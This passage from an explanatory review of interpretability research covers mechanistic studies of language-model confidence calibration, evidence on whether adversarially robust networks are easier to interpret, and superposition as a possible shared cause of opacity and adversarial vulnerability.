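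### Low calibration error without useful confidence

Zhao and colleagues then changed the ten most important components while the model rated its confidence. Ablation replaced each component's output with a fixed average from the prompts with the true answer. Steering subtracted a multiple of the average difference between the two kinds of prompt. The results on PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, were:

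| Model | Intervention | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 0.492 | 0.430 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ablation | 0.295 | 0.244 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Steering, strength 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ablation | 0.018 | 0.161 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Steering, strength 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |

A model that states the same confidence for every answer, as in the lender's constant prediction of 55.8%, can match an ECE as low as 0.018. The Brier score helps detect this. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

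Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 questions correctly. If it assigns 20% confidence to every answer, its ECE is 0, its Brier score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and its AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose it assigns 70% to 20 answers, of which 14 are correct, and 7.5% to the other 80, of which 6 are correct. Its ECE is still 0, but its Brier score falls to 0.098 and its AUROC rises to 0.81. Only the second set of confidence values helps a user decide which answers to check.

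Llama's ECE was lower with ablation, but its Brier score was lower with steering at strength 0.5, so steering at that strength almost certainly separated right answers from wrong ones better. Ablation puts the same values into ten components on every question, which probably removes information about individual answers. Stronger steering had a similar result, with Brier scores of 0.161 to 0.163. If Llama was right about 20% of the time, stating 20% confidence on every question would have scored just as well.

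After steering, Qwen's stated confidence was slightly more informative than a constant. Before steering, its average stated confidence was 66.1%, which together with its ECE implies an accuracy of about 17%. Stating 17% confidence for every answer would give a Brier score of 0.141, slightly worse than the steered model's 0.130. Zhao and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would have directly measured how well the model's confidence separates correct from incorrect answers.

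### The gap between internal and stated confidence

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) compared the direction that predicts a model's accuracy with the one that predicts its stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe's output correlated at 0.80 with how often the model answered a question correctly in 50 attempts. The cosine between the two directions was below 0.04 at every layer.

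A low cosine between the accuracy and confidence directions is weak evidence that the two signals are separate, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles. Miao and Ungar therefore found ten directions for each quantity and removed one set at a time, which showed that the signals are largely separate. A probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power without the ten accuracy directions, and a probe for accuracy kept 72% to 96% without the ten confidence directions.

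The relationship also depends on the prompt. When Miao and Ungar computed the directions from average activations instead of fitted probes, the cosine reached +0.26 if the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 if the model also had to solve the problem in the same response.

They used a probe to predict the accuracy for each question, then chose the steering strength that would make the model's stated confidence match that prediction. On mathematics problems, this reduced the ECE from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B, from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. Because the strength varies by question, the steered confidence can still be higher for easy problems than for hard ones. But the information about accuracy comes from the probe, so a developer could show users the probe's prediction instead.

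A model's stated confidence may predict whether it will give an answer better than whether the answer is correct. Kumaran asked eight models to answer questions and rate their confidence, then later had them choose between giving the answer to a user and saying "I don't know". Across 46 comparisons, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on activations recorded just after the answer, before the model received the instruction to choose, predicted the choice with an AUROC of 0.94. A similar probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66, about the same as combining the model's stated confidence and output probabilities. The two probes' directions were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of −0.01.

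Stated confidence is still partly related to the evidence for an answer. Kumaran also compared the directions for stated confidence and calibrated output probability. Their cosine similarity was 0.35 to 0.48 in the relevant layers of Gemma 4 and about 0.80 at one layer of Gemma 3 27B.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) give a more favourable account of Gemma 3 27B, whose stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71 on trivia questions. They found that the network computes a confidence signal just after the answer and retrieves it later to state a rating. Moving this signal from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, although the question and answer stayed the same. The signal also explained variation in stated confidence that the token probabilities did not, and they interpret it as an evaluation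 of the answer's quality. The circuit in the 3-billion-weight models, by contrast, hardly responded to whether the answer was true.

### What a mechanism adds

Developers can often improve calibration without understanding the network. Platt scaling, for example, fits a curve that converts stated confidence into the observed frequency of right answers. When Zhao and colleagues fitted this curve on half of their labelled answers and tested it on the other half, Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) on PopQA fell to 0.008, lower than with ablation. Zhao and colleagues present their interventions as evidence about what causes overconfidence and do not claim to outperform calibration methods like Platt scaling.

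Knowing the cause can still help a developer choose a remedy. If a model's stated confidence hardly depends on whether its answer is right, rescaling cannot add that information. The developer would have to connect the stated confidence to a better signal, as Miao and Ungar did, or retrain the model.

A probe can estimate uncertainty without explaining it. Cho and colleagues found the dimensions that separate correct from incorrect answers but could not say what each one represents. Their steering test shows that the direction causally influences the answers, but not how the network computes the signal or why the model's stated confidence does not reflect it.

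Results on small models may also not apply to larger ones. When Zhao and colleagues repeated their work on Qwen2.5-7B, the important components were again in the middle and late layers, and steering cut the ECE on PopQA from 0.647 to 0.068. But on a second dataset, ablation barely changed the ECE, which went from 0.626 to 0.615. Eusebi and colleagues found gains in models with about 70 billion weights, but only on multiple-choice questions. Models that write out long reasoning before answering may need different measures, because their uncertainty is spread over the whole text. In Kumaran's tests of such models, the model's stated confidence predicted correctness better than the answer's probability did in four of seven comparisons.

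## Whether adversarially robust models are easier to interpret

Probes and circuits help researchers interpret a network after training. Another approach is to train the network so that it is easier to interpret in the first place. Adversarial training does not have this aim, but researchers noticed in 2018 that it seemed to have this effect on image classifiers. The idea that robustness brings interpretability combines three claims:

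- Gradients with respect to the input look more meaningful to people.
- The features inside the network look more meaningful.
- The computation is simpler, so fewer parts of the network account for a given behaviour.

Experiments on image classifiers support the claims about gradients and internal features. The evidence about computation is newer and mixed, and it comes from a small language model.

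### Clearer gradients

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compared gradient maps from standard and adversarially trained classifiers of digits and photographs. The standard networks' maps looked like noise, while the robust networks' maps followed edges and other recognisable parts of the image, with no processing except rescaling and clipping. The researchers then attacked both kinds of network, allowing much larger changes to the images than in adversarial training. Attacks on a standard network produced noisy copies of the original image, but attacks on a robust one often produced what looked like a picture of another class.

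Tsipras and colleagues' explanation is that small pixel changes don't affect what people see, so a network that learns to ignore such changes has to rely on features closer to the ones people use. They judged the maps by eye and called these experiments exploratory.

They also proved that robustness can reduce accuracy. In their constructed problem, one feature matches the true answer 95% of the time and is hard to alter. Many other features are each weakly correlated with the answer, and averaging them gives more than 99% accuracy, but an attacker can reverse all these correlations with small changes. A classifier with an error rate of δ without an attack therefore has at most 19δ accuracy under attack, so one that is normally right 99% of the time falls to 19% or less.

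### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned this constructed problem into a general account of adversarial examples. They define a feature f as any function that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With the true answer y coded as +1 or −1, a feature is useful if

E[y × f(x)] > 0

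and robustly useful if

E[min over d ∈ S of y × f(x + d)] > 0

where S is again the set of allowed changes. Suppose the lender adds the applicant's bank balance on the day of application, and the average of y × f(x) is 0.1. The balance is useful for predicting repayment. If an attacker can shift it by 0.2 in either direction, the worst-case average is −0.1, so the feature is useful but not robust.

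To test whether image classifiers rely on such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a new class, such as cat.
2. Change the pixels slightly until a standard classifier outputs "cat". A person still sees a dog.
3. Label the altered image "cat".
4. Train a new classifier only on images made this way, then test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

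They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad classes. The test accuracies were:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

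Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The last row is the most striking, because every dog there might be labelled "cat". A classifier that learned what people see in those images would label real dogs as cats and get almost everything wrong. The new classifiers must have learned from the tiny changes, so those changes must contain patterns that also occur in ordinary images and help to classify them.

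Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that when the new class is chosen at random, the altered images may leak some visible information about it. Leakage is a poor explanation for the result in the last row, because the visible features there point to the wrong class. They also cite adversarial examples that do not use non-robust features, so these features are not the only cause of vulnerability.

On this account, a noisy gradient map may faithfully show a network's reliance on patterns people cannot recognise. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations of such a network cannot be both faithful and meaningful to people, and that methods for tidying them up hide features the network uses. On this view, developers have to change how they train the network to get explanations with both properties.

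### Clearer internal features

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) adjusted the pixels of one image until its activations just before a classifier's final layer nearly matched those of a second image. With a standard classifier, the adjusted image still looked like the first, but with a robust one it resembled the second, even when the second image belonged to a class absent from the training data.

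Researchers have also adjusted an image's pixels to make a single unit's activation as large as possible. In robust networks, this produced recognisable patterns, such as stripes or red limbs. The test images that activated the same unit most strongly contained the same pattern, which is evidence that the picture reflects what the unit responds to. Standard networks usually give meaningless pictures unless researchers add rules that favour natural-looking ones, which make it hard to tell how much of a picture comes from the network.

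### Why gradients align with images

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, looked for a mathematical reason why robust networks have clearer gradient maps. They measured how closely the gradient g matches the input x by their alignment,

α(x) = |x · g| / ‖g‖

where x · g is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖g‖ is the length of g. They measured robustness by the distance from x to the decision boundary, which is the length of the smallest change that alters the decision.

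In a linear model without a constant, such as the lender's, the alignment always equals the distance to the boundary. For the refused applicant, x is (0.2, 0.9) and g is (2, −1), so x · g = −0.5 and ‖g‖ = √5. The alignment is 0.5/√5, or about 0.224. The closest point on the boundary, an income of 0.4 and a debt of 0.8, is also about 0.224 away.

Adding a constant to the score makes the distance and the alignment differ. If the lender required a score above 1 instead of 0, the distance would rise to 1.5/√5 = 0.671, but the alignment would remain 0.224 because the weights would stay the same.

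Most neural networks contain many such constants, and they differ from the linear model in other ways too. For networks built from a common type of unit (ReLU), Etmann and colleagues proved that

ρ(x) ≤ α(x) + ‖x‖ × ‖u − v‖ + |β| / ‖h‖

Here ρ(x) is the distance to the boundary, estimated as if the network were linear around x. The gradient map shows the gradient of the winning class's score, and v is the direction of that gradient. The distance depends on the winning score's lead over its closest rival. The gradient of that lead is h, and u is the direction of h. The last term comes from β, the part of the lead that is due to constants. The alignment can be a poor guide to the distance if u and v differ greatly or β is large. If the network is strongly nonlinear, its gradient at x may also not describe its behavior as far away as the boundary.

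Etmann and colleagues trained networks to different levels of robustness by penalising large gradients. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, networks with higher median robustness also had higher median alignment. On handwritten digits, alignment rose with robustness and then levelled off. Across images within a single network, robustness and alignment were closely correlated for the digits but showed no visible correlation for ImageNet. A clear gradient map for one photograph is therefore no evidence that the network's prediction for it is hard to attack.

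### Aligned gradients without strong robustness

The link extends beyond adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found similar gradients under randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its output over noisy copies of the input. But *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports that training against very weak attacks also gives aligned gradients, although the resulting networks are not very robust. These networks were nearly as accurate as standard ones on ordinary images. A developer who only wants clearer gradients may therefore not need much robustness.

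Too much robustness can make gradients less clear. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) distinguish on-manifold changes to an image, which produce another realistic image (for instance, by altering the shape of an ear), from off-manifold changes, such as random speckle, which don't. They proved that the off-manifold share of a model's squared response to very small random noise equals the off-manifold share of its squared gradient. If the gradient has length 3 in the on-manifold directions and 1 in the others, both shares are 1/(9 + 1), or 10%.

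Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction, but a classifier needs some on-manifold sensitivity to tell classes apart. Reducing off-manifold sensitivity lowers accuracy only slightly, so training should reduce it first. When Srinivas and colleagues strengthened three kinds of robust training on CIFAR-10, off-manifold sensitivity fell first, while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant. With still stronger training, on-manifold sensitivity fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply.

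Srinivas and colleagues measured alignment by comparing each network's gradients with those of a separate model that generates realistic images, rather than judging it by eye. The similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then declined. They did not prove that robust training must behave this way, and the generative model is only a stand-in for an ideal classifier.

### Training for aligned gradients

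If robustness improves gradients, perhaps better gradients also improve robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this by training classifiers on ordinary images only, with the loss

L + λ × Σ over classes c of [1 − cos(g(c), t(c))]

where L is the usual loss, g(c) is the gradient of the score for class c, t(c) is a target gradient and λ sets the weight of the second term. The cosine depends only on direction. This matters because Etmann and colleagues had warned that a penalty for poor alignment might also shrink the gradients, which can itself make a network more robust.

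One simple target points from the image towards the average training image of class c. A more elaborate one comes from a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a convolutional network (ResNet-18) and a vision transformer. One attack limits the total length of the change to 0.5, and the other limits the change in each pixel to 8/255.

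| Network | Training | Ordinary images | Total-length attack | Per-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 | Class-average targets | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| ResNet-18 | Diffusion targets | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial (total length) | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Transformer | Standard | 80.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Transformer | Class-average targets | 79.0% | 13.7% | 0.2% |
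| Transformer | Diffusion targets | 85.8% | 61.0% | 22.1% |
| Transformer | Adversarial (total length) | 72.8% | 43.0% | 8.1% |

Training for aligned gradients thus made ResNet-18 much more robust without any training on attacked images. Increasing λ made the gradients look better and the network more robust. But the transformer with class-average targets had almost no resistance to the per-pixel attack, so the benefit depends heavily on the target gradients and the network. The diffusion model has also learned in detail how realistic images differ between classes, and some of the robustness may come from this.

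Training for better attributions has given similar results. According to *Saliency Guided Adversarial Training for Learning Generalizable Features* (2022), Chen and colleagues trained networks in 2019 so that their Integrated Gradients attributions would resist small input changes. The networks' predictions were about as robust as after ordinary adversarial training, and sometimes more so. Saliency-guided training, a more modest method described in the same paper, masks the features with the smallest gradients and trains the network to give a similar output without them. This makes the gradients less noisy, but less noise does not by itself make a network harder to attack.

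### Accuracy, appearance and other kinds of data

Adversarial training often makes a network less accurate on ordinary inputs. On ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues' standard network classified 76.13% of test images correctly and their robust one 57.90%. Under attack, the standard network's accuracy was 0.13% and the robust network's was 35.16%. On Restricted ImageNet, accuracy on ordinary images fell less, from 98.01% to 92.39%.

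*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that image classifiers need not lose accuracy to become robust. Images from different classes in the usual test sets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust, so the paper attributes the loss to current training methods. Tsipras and colleagues' proof still holds for the problem they constructed, but real images may not resemble that problem.

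Adversarial training also produces a different network, so explanations of the robust network may not apply to the original one.

A recognisable picture is not necessarily a useful explanation. Engstrom and colleagues warn that explanations designed to look appealing often have little to do with the model. Their own pictures avoid this problem because they come directly from the network. But most of these studies judged meaning by eye or by similarity to other images. They did not test whether someone who sees a gradient map can predict what the network will do, the kind of test Doshi-Velez and Kim propose.

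Alignment means even less for data other than images. Every applicant to the lender has the same gradient, 2 for income and −1 for debt, so it is equally easy to read for each of them. Yet its alignment with the applicant's figures is 0.224 for the refused applicant and 0 for an applicant exactly on the boundary. Etmann and colleagues note that even for images, alignment changes with how the pixels are encoded. Srinivas and colleagues add that a gradient can pick out the relevant part of an input only if some other part is irrelevant. When every feature helps the prediction, as income and debt do, even an ideal classifier's gradient highlights all of them.

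Some evidence from outside neural networks uses a measure of interpretability that does not depend on appearance. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) studied a classifier that combines simple rules and measured the complexity of its explanation by counting the different rules. Adding more noise during training made the classifier more robust and reduced the number of rules, but also lowered its accuracy.

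### Simpler features and smaller circuits

A network could have clear features and still combine them in a complicated way. Elimadi (2026) tested this in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, using GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million weights. Elimadi trained seven copies of the model further on the same billion tokens, one normally and six adversarially. The attacks altered the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, not the text.

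The main task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave the keys to", where the answer is "Anna". All seven models were right at least 99.4% of the time, so differences in accuracy could not explain differences in their circuits. The main comparison was between the normally trained model, whose loss rose by 1.642 under attack, and the most robust one, whose loss rose by 0.362.

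Elimadi then trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each model's activations. An SAE is a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The robust model's SAE reconstructed the activations with 2.65% less error. At the positions that mattered for the task, 1,196 of its features were active, compared with 1,612 for the normal model's SAE. One possible reason is that robust models have less superposition, meaning they represent fewer features in overlapping directions.

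To measure circuit size, Elimadi ranked the model's 32,491 connections by estimated importance and kept the top k. The other connections carried values from a prompt with the names swapped. The faithfulness of the resulting circuit is

F(k) = [Y(circuit) − Y(swapped)] / [Y(normal) − Y(swapped)]

where Y is the score of the correct name minus that of the wrong one. If Y is 4 for the whole model, −4 with every connection swapped and 3.2 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 7.2/8, or 90%. The number of connections needed at each level was:

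| Faithfulness | Normal model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The model with simpler features therefore had a smaller circuit only at high faithfulness. At 95% faithfulness, the normal model needed almost half of all its connections, while the robust model needed about 6%. At 70%, the normal model needed fewer than the robust model. Elimadi tested only circuit sizes that roughly doubled each time, so the ties may hide smaller differences.

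The advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in the other three robust models that passed a check against misleadingly weak attacks, and in a pair trained on different text. It is less clear whether the advantage holds for other tasks. On a second task, choosing a later year, the robust model also had a smaller circuit at 95%, but its score had fallen from 0.671 to 0.442, so the circuit may be smaller just because the model had lost some of the ability. The experiment also used only one small language model and one main method of finding circuits, and a circuit of 2,000 connections is still too large for a person to understand at a glance.

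## Superposition as a possible shared cause of opacity and adversarial vulnerability

One possible reason the robust GPT-2 model had simpler features is that it had less superposition, or overlap between feature directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) suggested that superposition makes networks both hard to read and easy to attack. If so, less superposition would explain why robust networks are often easier to interpret.

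The superposition hypothesis is that a network can represent more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. A layer with 20 neurons has 20 dimensions, so at most 20 directions can be at right angles to one another. If the layer represents 100 features, some of their directions must overlap. A single neuron then takes part in several unrelated features, and such "polysemantic" neurons are hard to interpret. The overlap could help an attacker too, because changing one feature also slightly changes every feature that overlaps it.

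The simplest case is antipodal superposition, in which two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions. A value of +0.8 means the first feature is active, and −0.8 means the second is. The sign shows which feature is active unless both are active at once, in which case they partly or fully cancel. If each is independently active 10% of the time, this happens in 1% of cases. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning rarely active.

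### The interference sum

Suppose a layer's activations h are a sum of features, where feature i has strength a(i) and a direction f(i) of length 1. To read feature j, the network projects h onto f(j) and gets

h · f(j) = a(j) + Σ over i ≠ j of a(i) × [f(i) · f(j)]

The first term is the feature's true strength. The rest is interference from the other active features, each weighted by its overlap with feature j.

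Suppose 50 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, which is typical of random directions in 100 dimensions. If each of the 50 changes by 0.05, it contributes 0.005 to the target. With random signs, the contributions mostly cancel, and their total is typically about √50 × 0.005 ≈ 0.035. An attacker who chooses the signs can make the contributions add up to 50 × 0.005 = 0.25, five times the effect of changing the target feature itself by 0.05.

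A network can filter out ordinary interference by subtracting a threshold and ignoring anything below it. A threshold of 0.1 would remove nearly all of the random interference in this example, but the coordinated attack would still exceed it by 0.15. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, add that an attacker can exploit overlap again at each layer, because false activations in one layer become inputs to the next.

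Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition could account for several known facts about adversarial examples. On their account, adversarial changes look like noise because they move many unrelated features, and robust networks lose accuracy because reducing the overlap between features leaves room for fewer of them. The account also fits the classifiers that learned from apparently mislabelled images, if the tiny changes in those images contained mixtures of features useful for classification.

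### Toy networks

To test the hypothesis, Gorton and Lewis used small networks whose true features they knew. Each network compresses 100 input features into 20 numbers and then tries to reconstruct the input:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and b contains the thresholds. Each feature the network represents has a direction of length about 1, so the sum of the squared weights in W is roughly the number of those features. Dividing that sum by the 20 dimensions gives the number of features per dimension. A network that represents 40 features has two per dimension and must be using superposition.

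The researchers controlled superposition by varying how often features were active, from 100% to 10% of the time, across 30 networks. They attacked each network with input changes one-tenth as long as a typical input. Networks with more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable, and the correlation between the two was about 0.99 under the attack that Elhage and colleagues had used. The data also differed between networks, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have made the networks with sparser features look more robust.

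In a test of the reverse direction, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension in networks trained on equally sparse data. In one pair of networks, the adversarially trained network had about half as much average interference between features as the other.

Vulnerability depended on the arrangement of the features as well as their number. It dropped sharply when the features formed antipodal pairs, probably because each feature then overlapped with only one other. Adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than expected from their number of features per dimension.

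### Evidence from an image classifier

Nobody knows the true features of a realistic network, so Gorton and Lewis could neither count them nor set the amount of superposition. They instead used versions of ResNet18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against attacks of different sizes. They trained SAEs on each version's activations and compared the reconstruction errors. With the same number of active features, the SAEs had lower errors on the more robust versions.

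Gorton and Lewis take the lower error as a sign of less superposition, because densely overlapping features are harder for an SAE to separate. They say they have no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that robust networks discard information, as their lower accuracy on ordinary images suggests. Less detailed activations would be easier to reconstruct whether or not the discarded features had overlapped with others.

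The attacks also activated more SAE features. In the last stage of the network, an average of 126 features were active for ordinary images, 128 under a weaker, one-step attack, and 351 under projected gradient descent. This fits the idea that a strong attack changes many features at once. But the SAE was trained on ordinary images, so it may use more features to represent activations from attacked images simply because they differ from its training data.

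The toy networks provide causal evidence that superposition affects robustness and that robustness affects superposition, but the ResNet18 experiments test only the effect of robustness on a proxy for superposition. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot say how much superposition contributes to the vulnerability of realistic networks.

### Predicting an attack from overlapping directions

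If attacks exploit overlap, a researcher who knows the directions should be able to calculate the best attack. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, did this for small classifiers that receive evidence for several classes and choose the class with the most. The networks had to compress the evidence into fewer dimensions than there were classes. To move the decision from class s to class t, the most effective change to the evidence for class i is proportional to

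v(i) · [v(t) − v(s)]

where v(i) is the direction that represents class i.

Consider three classes in two dimensions, with class 1 at (1, 0) and class 2 at (0, 1). An attacker wants to move the decision from class 1 to class 2. If class 3 lies at (0.71, 0.71), the formula gives changes in evidence of −1, +1 and 0 for classes 1, 2 and 3, so the attacker does not change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 lies at (0.71, −0.71), the changes are −1, +1 and −1.41. The attacker should then change the evidence for class 3 most, although the aim is only to move the decision between the other two classes.

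Attacks found by projected gradient descent closely matched this formula. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, compared with about 0 for random directions. This agreement is weak evidence for superposition, because it mainly confirms that a gradient-based attack follows the gradient. The networks were linear, so the formula is the gradient of the difference between two class scores and would hold without any overlap.

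Removing the overlap, by giving the network as many dimensions as classes, was a better test. The network learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues could check this because they could calculate the true class after every change. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. With five dimensions, it fell from 92.0% for five classes to 33.5% for twenty.

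Overlap may also explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting points on three kinds of data:

- When inputs were independent, the networks arranged their classes differently and only 5% of attacks transferred.
- When inputs for pairs of classes tended to be active together, the arrangements were more alike and 33% transferred.
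- When the data linked all the classes in a circle, so that neighbouring classes tended to be active together, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred.

Rotating all of a network's feature directions together provably leaves the best attack unchanged, because the attack depends only on how the directions overlap. Two networks can therefore share a weakness even if their individual neurons look different.

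Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Just before the final layer, they inserted a bottleneck with 2 to 10 dimensions. With two dimensions, the overlap between class directions predicted much of an attack's effect on classes other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. Accuracy under attack, however, hardly depended on the overlap:

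| Dimensions | Average overlap between classes | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Widening the bottleneck reduced the overlap by four-fifths but raised accuracy under attack by only 2.3 percentage points. Accuracy on ordinary images rose proportionally more, so accuracy under attack fell from about 20% of it to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues use these results to argue that a general loss of capacity does not explain the vulnerability. The results also suggest that overlap in the final layer influences the form of an attack much more than its chance of success. The main weakness may be overlap in earlier layers or something else.

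Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary. It isn't necessary, because small changes to the reported figures reversed the decision of the lender's two-weight model, which combines income and debt into one score and never has to recover them separately.

### When adversarial training adds features

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training can either reduce or increase superposition. They were testing the prediction that it should reduce superposition in every network if superposition is the main cause of vulnerability.

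They count features by entropy. After training an SAE on a layer's activations, they calculate p(i), the share of the total activity that belongs to SAE feature i across many inputs. The number of effective features is

F = e^H, where H = −Σ p(i) × ln p(i)

Four features with equal shares of the activity count as 4 effective features. If one has 70% of the activity and the others have 10% each, they count as only about 2.6. Dividing the effective number of features, F, by the number of neurons gives the effective features per neuron, and Bereska and colleagues define superposition as a value above 1.

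Adversarial training increased the number of effective features by up to 100% on simple two-class tasks and reduced it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Greater capacity had the opposite effect to greater task difficulty, as networks with only 8 hidden units lost features and networks with 512 gained them. In ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the deepest layers rose up to fourfold. This rise disappeared in a network a quarter as wide.

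Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network can become robust by adding features if it has spare capacity, but otherwise has to drop some. Results from several three-class tasks don't fit this conclusion neatly, because moderate adversarial training increased the number of features and stronger training reduced it below the starting level.

In realistic networks, Gorton and Lewis measured how well an SAE reconstructs the activations with a fixed number of active features, while Bereska and colleagues used SAEs to measure how evenly activity is spread over features across all inputs. Their disagreement is not mainly about how to define superposition, since the entropy measure and the measure based on squared weights each had a correlation of 0.99 with the reference values when Bereska and colleagues applied them to toy networks with known weights.

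The SAE's reconstruction error and the effective number of features, F, can change independently. Suppose every image activates two features equally. If the images together use four features equally often, F is 4, and if they use eight equally often, F is 8. An SAE could reconstruct the activations perfectly in both cases. A robust network could therefore have both a lower SAE error and more effective features.

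Neither measure gives the angles between features, which determine how much they interfere. Features have to overlap only when they outnumber the dimensions. Bereska and colleagues' SAEs had four times as many features as the layer had neurons, so F could not exceed four per neuron. In any layer where F rose fourfold, the ordinary network must have had at most one effective feature per neuron, so by this measure the layer had no superposition for adversarial training to remove.

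The difference in tasks may matter as much as the difference in measures. Gorton and Lewis's networks sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, while Bereska and colleagues' ResNet-18 used ten. On Bereska and colleagues' account, the harder task should lead to fewer features, which is what Gorton and Lewis report. Applying both measures to the same networks would help to separate the two explanations, but neither paper did so outside toy networks. SAE settings also affect the count. In one test with a weak penalty on activity, the number of effective features kept growing with the size of the SAE, because the SAE split single features into several.

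### Which features adversarial training drops

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposed that adversarial training reduces superposition in toy networks because it drops non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to fit into the same space. This explanation builds on the distinction between robust and non-robust features.

Elimadi used the same kind of network as Gorton and Lewis, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, but chose in advance which features were robust, giving 30 of them values of up to 6.0 and the other 70 values of up to 0.2. At all four levels of sparsity tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At the two highest levels, with features active 12% and 10% of the time, the normally trained network dropped none, so adversarial training caused the loss at those levels.

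However, the chosen values made this result likely. The attack could change an input by up to one-tenth of the average input's length. Under the published procedure for generating the data, this limit is between about 0.9 and 1.4, several times the largest value a weak feature can have. An attacker could therefore erase any weak feature or replace it with a much larger false signal, but could change an active strong feature by less than a third.

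Keeping the weak features also did little to reduce the network's loss. The loss is the squared reconstruction error, and the strong features are 30 times larger, so dropping one strong feature increases the loss 900 times as much as dropping one weak feature. Dropping all 70 weak features increases it less than a tenth as much as dropping a single strong one. The experiment shows that adversarial training removes features that are small compared with the attack. The non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described are fragile but useful for classification, whereas Elimadi's network only had to reconstruct its input.

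The four levels of sparsity, 0.78, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90, came from the range in which the adversarially trained network consistently dropped more features. Elimadi excluded the extremes because both networks dropped most features at 0.70 or below and kept them all at 0.98 or above. The effect therefore depends on how sparse the features are, and it appears at every reported level partly because the levels were chosen from this range. Elimadi notes that the explanation still needs testing in realistic networks.

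### Whether neurons are as mixed as researchers assumed

The other half of the hypothesis is that superposition makes networks hard to read. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, the interpretability company where Gorton and Lewis did their work, challenged this in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for polysemantic neurons and that superposition did not cause the mixing they saw in early models.

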